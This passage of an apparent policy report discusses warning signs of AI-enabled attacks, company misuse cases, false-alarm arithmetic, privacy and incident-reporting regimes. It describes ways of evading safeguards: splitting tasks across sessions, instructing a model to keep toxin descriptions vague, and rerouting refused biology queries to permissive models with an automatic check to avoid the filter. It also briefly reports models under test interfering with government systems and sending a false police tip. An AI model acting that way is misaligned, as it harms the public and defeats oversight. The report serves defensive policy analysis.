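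A suspicious user's requests reveal the most when someone reads them together. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen that was using Claude to write guidance software for rockets and had split the work across many sessions to hide its purpose. Within hours of test-firing a rocket, in a test that apparently failed, the group's engineers asked Claude what had gone wrong, so Anthropic's records held evidence of the weapons test on the day it happened.

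A single purchase can be just as hard to interpret. One user, apparently a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, had Claude find intermediaries in China and Hong Kong and draft requests for quotations that concealed the final customers. Anthropic says such activity is hard to identify because each request looks mundane. Claude also wrote the user's briefings to a director, which were far more revealing because they described the arrangement as a way to evade European trade controls.

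Panjabi's warning sign for biology is an order for an AI-generated sequence of concern, either from a DNA supplier or through an automated laboratory. He supports watermarks and tracing tools to identify such designs, but until those are common, an order for any dangerous sequence should count as a warning sign, whether a person or an AI designed it.

Signs of early harm are the least ambiguous type of indicator, but they appear last. Hospitals need records of normal admissions, as in the Cambodian case, because a dozen patients with pneumonia may be ordinary in January and alarming in July. Network operators have even less time to react than hospitals. Anthropic describes an intruder who went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so a warning sign checked once a day would have come too late.

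### Signs months ahead and signs hours ahead

Signs with long lead times show that more people could soon attempt an attack, but not who will attack or when. They give a government a reason to speed up software repairs or buy more medical supplies. Signs that appear only hours ahead often point to a particular building or network, but by then responders can use only what they have already prepared.

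Slow-moving and urgent indicators need different staff. A small group of analysts can review model tests and open releases every month and debate what they mean. Someone has to be on duty at all hours to notice urgent signs such as altered hospital backups, and that person needs a short list of what to look for and should not have to consult a committee. Most user requests and purchases need a few days of checking, but an AI provider that sees a user describe an attack planned for that evening has to treat it as an emergency. Agencies also have to decide in advance how to respond to each sign.

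### A proposed American framework

No single American agency collects all of this in its normal work. Rosen and Covino's *After Mythos* proposes an AI-specific indicators and warning framework led by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies. CAISSI and the National Cyber Director would help develop it. The framework would set out observable indicators that frontier capabilities are nearing levels of national-security concern. ODNI and the National Security Council would tie those indicators to responses such as stronger export controls or more investment in automated defence.

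Rosen and Covino also want ODNI to build a dedicated capability to track adversaries' computing power, models, research, skilled workers and plans for using AI. ODNI would combine classified intelligence with the information about companies' risks and test results that CAISSI is better placed to gather. Harris and colleagues asked for a framework of indications and warnings in 2024, but Rosen and Covino's proposal is clearer about who would run it.

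The design suits the first two families, capability and spread, especially where the concern is a foreign state, but it suits a lone poisoner less well. The proposal gives no part to the health department or to DNA suppliers, which could see the earliest physical signs of a biological attack. It is also uncomfortable to have an intelligence office keep records of what ordinary Americans ask a chatbot. ODNI could reasonably run the list of long-range signs while health, police and cyber agencies run the others, as long as they all use the same scenarios.

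### Anthropic's five biological cases

In September 2026 Anthropic published five cases of customers using Claude for biology that could support weapons development. It said it knew of no private company that had publicly shared this kind of evidence before.

| Research | What Anthropic saw | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Making a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity | A request for help with a grant application for work at a military institute, through a platform that hid where its users were | Filters blocked the request. Anthropic banned the accounts and told authorities and other AI companies. The operator was back within days |
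| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Thousands of messages over several weeks, sent through American servers from an account with an auto-generated username | Filters had confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic banned the account |
| How relatives of the smallpox virus evade immunity | A grant application that Claude Opus 5 drafted in about an hour for a customer of a reseller | Filters let it through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. Anthropic banned the account |
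| A collection of venom molecules | A state-supported search for medicines that also covered molecules with paralysing effects | Filters largely let it through. Anthropic banned the account for use from an unsupported region |
| Redesigning toxins | Progress reports in which the researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of the toxins vague | Filters largely let it through. Anthropic banned the account for use from an unsupported region |

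None of the five cases is a known terrorist plot. Anthropic says the people involved are working scientists and does not assert that they meant harm. Some of the experiments could also lead to vaccines or painkillers. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* reports that Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that users don't announce a plan to kill everybody as a comic-book villain would. The company says it erred on the side of caution in all five cases.

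The context of a request was often a better indicator of misuse than its biological content. A military address, a disguised location or an instruction to keep a progress report vague is a stronger warning sign than a question about a virus, which thousands of students might ask. However, people in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve may disguise their location just to use Claude.

Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, as well as the specific agents and techniques, saying that identifying the scientists could expose them to harm. The omissions also keep outsiders from checking whether the research was as Anthropic describes it, whether the scientists had approval, or how much Claude helped. The National (2026) quotes a user on X who complained that the company's claims "cannot be verified", which is true of most of the details. Anthropic also has a commercial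 interest in its conclusion that the most capable biological models belong in programmes for trusted users. The outline is still probably right, because a company that only wanted to advertise its safeguards would be unlikely to report that they let three of the five projects through.

A government could check more without exposing anybody by having cleared officials read the original records of a few cases and a random sample of those Anthropic judged harmless. Without that sample, nobody outside the company can tell whether its investigators find most of the worrying projects or only the careless ones.

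### OpenAI's bans

On 25 July 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons since an upgrade the previous summer. Some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought high-school biology students could follow, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that biology and terrorism experts who read some of the conversations found them dangerously accurate.

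OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not tell the authorities, and no law required it to. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) asks whether it should have told them. Outsiders don't know how many of the users were writers, students or people testing the safeguards, whether any of them bought materials, or how many opened new accounts. The figure of "hundreds" is hard to interpret without knowing how OpenAI searched.

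The Decoder adds that OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn, although employees had kept finding troubling answers. The change may have had good technical reasons, but a government that relied only on the company's rating would have seen the danger appear to fall while the worrying conversations continued.

### The false-alarm problem

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when plotters are very rare. Suppose a billion people use AI and 100 of them are planning a mass attack. A detector that flags 99% of the plotters and 0.1% of everyone else would flag 99 plotters and about a million innocent people (0.001 × 999,999,900).

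Now add an independent sign, such as a suspicious purchase, that picks out half the plotters and 0.1% of the innocent.

| | Plotters | Innocent people | Chance that a person in the group is a plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 999,999,900 | 1 in 10 million |
| Flagged by the filter | 99 | About 1,000,000 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Also flagged by the purchase | About 50 | About 1,000 | About 1 in 21 |

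Raising the filter's detection rate from 99% to 100% would catch only one more plotter, while cutting its false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would spare 900,000 innocent people from being flagged. For the filter alone to flag as many plotters as innocent people, its false-alarm rate would have to be about one in ten million, which is hardly realistic for a filter that judges conversations.

Requiring a second sign also makes police investigations affordable. If company staff spent ten minutes on each of the million flags, the work would take about 167,000 hours, or roughly 100 people for a year, which a large AI company could pay for. If police instead spent 40 hours on each person flagged, they would need more than 20,000 officers for a year. Investigating only the 1,050 or so people with both signs would take 25 officers. Quick checks should therefore come first, and police should get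 involved only after a second sign.

Requiring both signs misses half the plotters. The calculation also depends heavily on the two signs being independent, but innocent people who ask chatbots about viruses are often biologists, and biologists buy DNA. If the purchase sign applied to 5% of the flagged innocent people instead of 0.1%, 50,000 of them would remain alongside the 50 plotters, and only about one in a thousand of those remaining would be a real threat. A better second sign would be something biologists rarely do, such as lying to a supplier about their employer.

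The number of plotters is also a guess. If there were only one in the world, investigators using the two signs together would have about an even chance of finding that person, and they would also pick out a thousand innocent people. They have to expect that nearly everyone they look at has done nothing wrong, and act accordingly.

False alarms also cause harm. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. A warning system that flags every question about a pathogen as suspicious will hinder the people most needed in an emergency.

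### Privacy

The software filter in the example finds 99 plotters by examining a billion people's conversations. Many of those people confide in a chatbot about illness, money or marriage, and some would stop if they thought the police might read their conversations. Combining AI records with purchase or medical data would be even more intrusive.

A government can limit the intrusion by leaving the records with the companies that hold them. Companies could send only flags that meet an agreed standard, use software to check for matches before any official sees a name, and delete unmatched flags after a few months. An independent body could publish the number of innocent people flagged each year. These measures don't remove the risk that a later government will use the system to look for protesters, so the law should restrict its use to mass-casualty attacks and comparable damage.

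Some business customers have agreements that the AI provider will keep no record of their conversations. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want this. But the platform in Anthropic's mosquito-virus case used such an arrangement to hide its users' content, and Anthropic now argues that providers need at least basic records to identify misuse. A reasonable compromise would be to offer these agreements only to customers whose identity the provider has checked, and to require resellers to know who their own users are.

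It would be better to write rules on data collection and surveillance before an attack. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) warns that a major AI-enabled attack could bring mandatory data collection and surveillance, and legislators in a hurry are unlikely to write narrow laws.

### Displacement to unmonitored models

Monitoring also changes what people do. The operator in the mosquito-virus case rewrote its platform so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. It added an automatic test that failed if one of those questions reached Claude. The Yemeni group had built simulation tools that work offline.

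Suppose 40 of the 100 plotters in the earlier example move to models nobody monitors. The filter now flags 59 plotters instead of 99, and the two signs together identify 30 instead of 50. False alarms hardly change, because innocent users have little reason to leave. The public gives up as much privacy as before but gets less protection.

A plotter who leaves a hosted service can sometimes still be detected. Hadley points out in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) that companies also run open-weight models for customers on cloud computers, and could look for signs of misuse as a chatbot provider does. Someone using his own machine still has to buy materials or enter a network. A sensible planner would therefore put more effort into monitoring purchases and early harm as open-weight models improve.

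Banning an account can push the user elsewhere, and investigators may learn more by watching the account for a while. But watching is dangerous if the model is still giving the user useful help. A company could keep refusing the harmful requests while it asks the authorities whether to close the account. It could wait no more than a few days for an answer, so that asking doesn't become a reason for doing nothing.

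### Missed warnings

Terrorist groups have probably been using AI for longer than most governments realised. For *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, Juelich (2026) interviewed former members of Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, who said they had begun using AI years earlier. Interviewing defectors and prisoners is slow, but it can reveal uses of AI that companies' filters missed.

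In November 2025 an explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi killed several people. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that, according to the monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism, an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand. Its questions may have been a chance to notice the cell, though they don't prove that AI made the bomb possible, since bomb-making advice existed long before chatbots. After any such attack, investigators should establish which warning signs existed, who had them and whether anyone checked them, and then correct the list of indicators.

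In March 2026, the chairman of a subcommittee of the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) asked GAO to examine how police and intelligence agencies work with technology companies to detect terrorists' use of AI. His letter said the nature and scope of the challenges were "not well understood".

Sceptics think overreaction is the larger danger. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* argues that many of the feared uses remain hypothetical and that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable tools to sophisticated ones. The historical point is sound, but a chatbot is now one of the cheap tools. Terrorists' preference for such tools is a reason to watch ordinary explosives and firearms alongside pathogens. Breaking Defense's contributor urges AI companies to give conventional attacks similar importance to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, and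 to hire people who understand terrorism. A filter designed to detect only dangerous biology would probably have missed the New Delhi cell.

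## Getting warnings from companies to the agencies that need them

AI companies need to pass two kinds of warning to the police forces, health agencies and software firms that can act on them. A company may discover that a model can do something dangerous, such as finding flaws in the software that runs power stations, or it may suspect that a customer is planning an attack. Experts can usually take a few days to check a finding about a model, but a suspicion about a customer may require a faster response, and it concerns a person who has a right to privacy.

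The table sets out a workable route for each kind. The times are suggestions, not legal deadlines.

| Step | Dangerous capability | Suspicious user |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds it | The developer's testers, CAISSI or an outside researcher | The AI company's filters and investigators, or a DNA supplier |
| Who checks it | A second team repeats the test, and specialists judge whether it matters outside the laboratory | An investigator reads the account's history, and the FBI compares it with its own records |
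| Who receives it | A single government clearinghouse | A named FBI desk with someone on duty at all hours |
| Who else must know | Agencies and firms that can repair systems or prepare for an attack | Other AI companies and suppliers the person may turn to; health agencies if he has obtained material |
| How fast | Days if the model is unreleased; hours if it is already public or stolen | At once if an attack seems imminent; within a day if there is a second sign; otherwise no report |

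### Reporting a suspicious user

Suppose a filter flags an account on Monday morning. By noon a company investigator has read three weeks of the user's conversations and found that he broke one project into harmless-looking pieces and lied about working at a university. The investigator calls the FBI desk, and the company leaves the account open but keeps refusing his harmful requests. That evening an FBI agent learns that a DNA supplier turned down an order from the same address a month ago, which gives police grounds to ask a judge for a warrant. On Tuesday the FBI agrees that the company should close the account. Other AI companies receive his payment and device details in a scrambled form that lets them check whether they have the same customer without giving them his name.

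Warnings reach the right agency only if a company's investigator knows whom to call. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 directed the FBI and ODNI to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI*. The investigator also needs to know when to call. Anthropic alerted the authorities and other AI companies to the operator in its mosquito-virus case, whereas OpenAI did not tell the authorities about the users it suspended over weapons questions. If companies shared a standard for reporting, such as harmful requests plus one independent sign, a plotter's chance of being reported would depend less on which chatbot he used.

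The Stored Communications Act, an American privacy law from 1986, lets a provider give the authorities a customer's messages without a warrant if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. In less urgent cases, police usually need a warrant to read the messages. It isn't clear how all of the act applies to chatbots. The company also has to decide for itself whom to investigate. If the FBI tells it whose conversations to search, a court may treat the company's staff as agents of the government and exclude the evidence they find.

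The FBI should later tell the company whether each report was useful, even if it can only say yes or no. Otherwise the company's investigators will keep sending the same kinds of false alarm.

### The 2024 proposal for coordinated disclosure

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most detailed scheme for reporting dangerous capabilities. A dual-use capability is one that people can use for both protection and harm. The four-step scheme borrows from cybersecurity, where someone who finds a software flaw normally tells the maker privately and publishes the details only after the maker has had time to fix it.

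1. A finder discovers the capability. This may be a company employee, a government tester, a contractor or an independent researcher.
2. The finder reports it to a coordinator, a government clearinghouse that sorts the reports and decides which ones matter.
3. The coordinator passes the important reports to defenders, meaning the agencies and companies that can do something about them. A lead agency runs a working group for each type of risk.
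4. The defenders check the finding and prepare, with as much time as possible before the information becomes public.

*An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*, a shorter version for Congress published by the Federation of American Scientists, follows an invented case through these steps. A company finds that an unfinished model can detect and exploit flaws in simulated computer systems by itself. It tells the coordinator, who passes the report to CISA. CISA confirms that the model can find certain flaws in old systems, then signs a contract with the developer and infrastructure operators to use the model to find and repair those flaws before attackers have the same capability.

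FAS estimated that the coordinator would need $8 million a year at first to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. That is cheap if even one report prevents a serious attack. Deciding what belongs in a report is the larger difficulty. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed said, without prompting, that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. A vague definition can lead companies to report everything, for fear of punishment, or to hold back reports that might fall outside the law's protections. The study cites the American tip line for child sexual abuse material as a system that has problems managing its reports.

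Timing disclosure is also harder in biology than in software. A software maker can issue a fix and then explain the flaw, but there may be no equivalent fix for a model that helps people make a pathogen. Defenders could use the time before disclosure to improve DNA screening or stock medicines. The public could eventually learn that the capability exists, but the working method may have to stay secret indefinitely.

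FAS proposed compulsory reporting only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, which would limit the burden to a few large companies. Specialised biological models typically need far less computing power, so the government would probably hear about the open-source biological design tool in one of O'Brien and colleagues' two cases only if someone volunteered the information.

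The scheme was also meant to build on the 2023 executive order, which required developers to report to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office. FAS warned that a new administration might overturn those rules, and the next one did. No general American clearinghouse for capability reports replaced them.

### Testing agreements and the 30-day window

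CAISI does part of the finder's job by testing models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. But Rosen and Covino point out that the agreements seem to cover only models that a company intends to release. Companies usually use their most advanced models internally first, and sometimes never release them. A thief or a malicious employee might therefore misuse a model that the government has never tested.

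The June 2026 executive order gives the government up to 30 days of early access to covered frontier models. The law firm Ropes & Gray explains that this window comes before release to other "trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together, so the public may have to wait longer. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials.

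Thirty days is enough to run tests and warn a few important organisations, but not to repair much. In the earlier hypothetical example, finding one flaw, fixing it and installing the fix took 26 weeks, so thirty days would cover about a sixth of that. A slow release through trusted partners would have to provide the rest of the time.

Developers also have reasons to hesitate. Ropes & Gray notes that protections for their trade secrets had not yet been negotiated when the order was issued, and that a company cannot know in advance whether its model will meet a classified standard. A foreign developer may also be reluctant to give a model to an American signals-intelligence agency.

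### The AI cybersecurity clearinghouse

The same order created a Treasury-led AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, in which the government and volunteers from industry work together to find, check and fix software flaws. In July, Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported that AI developers and providers of essential services would formally join to share information about vulnerabilities.

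This is the nearest existing equivalent of the 2024 proposal's coordinator, and it could relieve the bottleneck that Glasswing exposed if it sends each flaw to someone who can fix it. But it deals with flaws in software, so it would be of little use to a developer whose model turned out to be alarmingly good at virology, or to an investigator worried about a customer.

Companies also warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Its slides for a workshop in May, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), list three subjects on which members share information: weaknesses in models, threats to the models themselves, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Warnings about individual customers who may be planning attacks don't clearly fit any of these. The forum takes no part in compulsory reporting,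 and it cautions in the slides that reporting mandates cannot replace the ability to respond.

### The federal push for incident reports

In October 2026 the White House demanded faster reporting after Anthropic disclosed that models under test had interfered with government systems. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) describes the administration's more active stance. The White House task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting. The demand has political force, but no statute backs it yet.

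Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the task force's leaders, is designing the reporting system. Stan says it should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards). Including jailbreaks would make the system more useful against misuse than one that covered only accidents.

The official guidance so far covers AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, when they act without instruction. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends ten voluntary practices, one of which is to notify the government. The guidance provides channels to all three bodies for reporting incidents and near-misses, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). But it treats actions directed by a hostile person as instructed,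 so it gives companies no standard for reporting malicious users.

### California, New York and the EU

The binding deadlines come from the states and from Europe.

| Law | What developers must report | To whom | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury after someone steals or alters model weights, or after loss of control; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | The state Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority if life is in imminent danger | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if the danger is imminent |
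| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Broadly the same kinds of safety incident | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred |
| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; for companies that sign the code, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |

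*Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang and Kodama, 2025) finds that the EU code and recent state laws are converging on requiring developers to maintain written safety policies. Their reporting duties still differ a good deal. Under the EU code, developers must report the theft of a model's weights within five days. In California, they must report it only if someone dies or is injured, by which time the thief may have had the model for months.

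These laws require companies to report more about dangerous capabilities than about dangerous customers. California requires large developers to send the emergency office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. Companies that sign the EU code must give the AI Office a report on a new model's risks by the time the model goes on the market. But a customer's request for help with a pathogen doesn't meet the definition of an incident in any of the three if the customer hasn't yet hurt anyone.

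*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes requiring developers to write a "national security case" before releasing a model, explaining why the release is safe. Any event that weakened a claim in that case would count as an incident, which the developer would have to report to a government agency within 24 hours. If the case claimed, for example, that filters stop novices from getting help with pathogens, the developer would have to report a reliable jailbreak even if nobody had yet used it to cause harm.

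That is a much better trigger than injuries for preventing an attack. It could also produce a flood of minor reports, because testers find weaknesses in safeguards all the time. The Frontier Model Forum's slides warn against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. A sensible compromise would be a short notice within 24 hours for serious weaknesses and a full explanation some weeks later.

Shorter deadlines help little when the company is slow to notice a problem. Hoefer describes a case in which an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Detection took about two months and notification perhaps a week or two, so a 24-hour rule would have removed only a small part of the delay. Regulators should ask for the date of the event as well as the date of discovery, because the gap between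 them shows how good the company's monitoring is.

### Three proposals for a hub

With so many separate channels, an agency may see one piece of evidence without knowing that another agency or a company has the evidence that explains it. Three proposals would combine this evidence.

Rosen and Covino want the White House to make ODNI the federal fusion point for AI risk information, with help from CAISSI. At a fusion point, or fusion centre, analysts combine information from several sources. ODNI would send the results to agencies' chief AI officers and to industry through dedicated channels at different levels of classification. Part of this has already happened informally, since the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the White House task force.

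In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues for an AI threat fusion centre that connects government and companies. Her main concern is biology. Biological attacks are rare, and the intelligence about them is highly secret. The government has no standing channel for discussing them with AI companies, although channels already exist for discussing cyberattacks, which are common.

In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposes a weekly AI risks council. Technical leaders from the AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials to examine incidents, near-misses and new capabilities, including those of open-weight and foreign models. They would consider the most dangerous plausible explanation of the evidence and what to do if it were true. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment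 for one White House official, who could order more tests, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president.

The council could start soonest because, according to Easterly, it needs no new agency or law. CISA ran a similar group, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, when she led the agency. She calls it imperfect but says it proved that fierce competitors will cooperate on security. A weekly meeting suits slow trends but is far too slow for reports about a suspicious user, which would wait three and a half days on average if they arrived at random times.

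| Obstacle | ODNI hub | Public-private fusion centre | Weekly council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Has the intelligence, but must remove secrets before most companies can read it | Company staff with security clearances could work with it directly | Executives could see it, but perhaps not the engineers who need it |
| Antitrust law | Low risk if companies report separately | Higher risk, because rivals' staff would work together | Higher risk, because rivals would discuss unreleased models |
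| Liability | Reports may surface in lawsuits | The same, plus disputes over what each company learned | Assessments would record what companies had been told |
| User privacy | Poor place for records of ordinary users | Acceptable if names stay with companies and police | Little problem, since members don't need names |
| Mistrust | High, because the director also leads the task force pressing companies | Lower if companies help to write the rules | Depends on how the White House official uses the assessments |

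### Secrecy and privacy

Secrecy keeps intelligence agencies from telling AI companies what to search for in their records. An agency that tells a company which toxin a hostile group wants may expose an informant. Giving a few company investigators security clearances would help, as would sending companies short unclassified alerts that name a broad class of substances and leave out how the agency knows.

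The government has also kept its procedures secret. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that the administration was developing secret safety measures with companies while lawmakers criticised its strategy as "ad-hoc". The government has good reasons to hide test methods and sources, but much less reason to hide which office receives reports, how many it gets or how quickly it answers them.

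Privacy is a strong argument for keeping the two kinds of warning apart. Analysts who want to know whether a model can design a toxin don't need customers' names, and police need only the names of the few people who meet the reporting standard. A capability hub that never receives names can include company staff and foreign partners at much less risk to ordinary users.

### Antitrust and liability

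Rival companies that share information risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids them to coordinate in ways that reduce competition. Discussing jailbreaks is probably harmless, but agreeing to delay releases could look like collusion. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies antitrust and liability protection when they share qualifying cyber threat information. Ropes & Gray advises participants in the AI clearinghouse to confirm that the Act covers what they share.

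That protection runs only until 11 December 2026. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want it extended to 2035. *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that the renewal is stuck in the Senate, where Rand Paul insists that any long-term extension include a provision on speech. The timing is awkward because the task force spent part of November discussing how to get critical sectors to report AI-powered attacks (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*).

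Renewing the act would not be enough, because it covers cybersecurity and would not protect a report that a model can help with pathogens. FAS suggested that Congress give reports on model capabilities the same protections and exempt them from freedom-of-information requests. Congress could do both in the bill that renews the act.

The risk of lawsuits also discourages companies from reporting. A candid report shows what failed and when the company knew, and Hoefer observes that this is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The task force has recommended at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026). Broad immunity would let a negligent company escape liability by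 reporting its own failures. A fairer rule would bar courts and regulators from using the report itself as evidence but let them act on what they learn elsewhere.

### Mistrust after June 2026

Companies also worry about what the government will do with a report. In June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models over a jailbreak that the company considered narrow. Hersman compares the episode to a "pickup game" in which both sides made up the rules as they went, and says that trust is now low. A company that expects to lose a product if it reports a problem has a reason to test less thoroughly, or to have its lawyers write the report.

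The choice of clearinghouse can make this worse. FAS preferred BIS in 2024, but BIS administers export controls, which the government used against Anthropic. CAISSI would now be a better choice. It is also in the Commerce Department, but it is part of NIST, which is a standards institute and not a regulator. FAS had listed CAISSI's predecessor as an alternative for that reason.

Michael's two roles pose the same problem. He is designing the reporting system, and he has also threatened uncooperative companies with export controls, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Such threats may lead companies to file more reports, but they probably won't make the reports more candid.

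Goodwill isn't enough either, as OpenAI's silence about its suspended users showed. A better arrangement would combine a legal duty to report with published rules on what happens after a report, so that companies can predict the consequences of reporting honestly. The office that receives capability reports should also be separate from the office that can punish the company, except where someone has concealed a danger.

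### Sharing warnings with allies

An attacker in one country can use an American model against a hospital in another, so a national warning system will miss people who need the warning. Test results are the easiest thing to share. Rosen and Covino recommend that CAISSI and the UK AI Security Institute exchange more information, evaluate models jointly and lend each other staff. Two teams that run the same test can also catch each other's mistakes before a government acts on a false result.

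Allied cyber agencies should hear about a serious flaw in an American company's software at the same time as CISA, before the company publishes a repair. Attackers can study a published repair to work out what was wrong, then target hospitals in Britain or Japan that haven't installed it.

Reports about individuals need more care. The company or the FBI should send them to police in the country where the suspect is, but only if that country's courts and privacy laws offer adequate protection. An agreement between Britain and the United States already lets British authorities request data directly from American companies in serious criminal cases. Most countries have no such arrangement and depend on slower requests between governments.

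Allies also need to agree on when a national problem becomes a shared one. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* points out that countries' approaches to reporting and escalation vary widely, and that escalation has to happen early enough for joint containment to work. Rules on reporting stolen weights, for example, differ between the EU and the United States. If a developer reports a theft to the EU but doesn't voluntarily tell the US government, American officials could learn from Europeans that someone has stolen an American model.

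Some warnings should also go to rival countries. If CAISI found that a new Chinese open-weight model gave serious help with pathogens, Chinese DNA suppliers would need to watch for suspicious orders, and the developer might agree to hold back its next release. American officials could share the conclusion and the level of risk without revealing the questions that produced the dangerous answers.

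## Agreeing in advance what each warning sets off

A warning that reaches the right agency does little good if officials then spend a week arguing about what to do. When two people in Cambodia caught bird flu in 2023, Panjabi's team had already decided that only sustained spread between people would trigger an alert to President Biden. The stakes were high because about half of known human cases of this flu have been fatal and almost nobody is immune. Panjabi writes that if the two infections had been the start of a pandemic, the government would have had to commit billions of dollars to vaccines and treatments within days.

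### The parts of a trigger

A complete trigger has six parts.

- An observation, worded so that two officials with the same evidence would agree on whether it has happened.
- A required level of confidence, such as a second team repeating a test result.
- A named decision-maker, with a deputy for nights and holidays.
- An action that the decision-maker already has the legal power to take.
- A deadline for deciding and for acting.
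- A condition for ending the action.

Planners are most likely to forget to set the conditions for lifting a restriction. Officials are blamed if they lift a restriction and an attack follows, but they rarely have to answer for the harm done by keeping it, so restrictions tend to stay in place after they are no longer needed.

Panjabi wants the same discipline for AI and biology. Bill Gates warned in September 2026 that AI had crossed dangerous thresholds that year, and Panjabi replies that nothing followed because nobody had decided what should happen when they were crossed. He proposes three triggers, and the last column adds an illustrative first step for each.

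| Observation | Panjabi's paired action | A possible first step |
|---|---|---|
| Someone without advanced training uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to need an expert's judgement | Independent evaluators try to break models' safeguards before release, in place of voluntary company disclosures | CAISSI tries to repeat the finding within a week |
| Someone orders an AI-generated sequence of concern from a DNA supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory | Watermarks and tracing tools for biological design systems | The supplier holds the order and calls the FBI the same day |
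| AI has substantially reduced the hands-on experience that dangerous work requires | Wider screening by DNA suppliers and cloud laboratories, and on benchtop synthesizers | Suppliers tighten customer checks within a month |

Panjabi's actions are good policies, but they take months or years, so a government should start on them before it sees any of the three signs.

Defences that take longer to prepare need earlier triggers. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) makes this point, noting that a few weeks' head start may have been enough for defenders to repair software, but that vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take far longer. A warning sign that justifies only a telephone call in cybersecurity may therefore justify a large purchase in biology.

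### Preventive actions from mild to severe

The government has six main ways to act before an attack. Most of them depend on companies' cooperation.

| Action | Legal power in the United States | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| Private notice of a weakness to the company that can fix it | None needed | Very little, though users stay exposed until the repair |
| Patching campaign for flawed software | CISA can order civilian federal agencies to install fixes; most private firms take part voluntarily | Staff time, interruptions and the occasional faulty fix |
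| Stronger safeguards on a model | No general power to order them; officials have to negotiate | More refusals of harmless requests |
| Vetted access only | Voluntary under the June 2026 executive order; export licences, on disputed authority | Anyone left off the list loses the tool, including small security teams |
| Delayed release | Voluntary, with up to 30 days of early government access | Everyone waits for the improvement, including defenders |
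| Withdrawal of a released model | Export controls, on disputed authority | Work in progress stops, perhaps without notice |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows that voluntary and compulsory measures can be hard to tell apart. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI limited the model to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. On 8 July the administration cleared a broad launch. No law required OpenAI to wait those twelve days, but two weeks before the launch the government had forced a competitor's models off the market.

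### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

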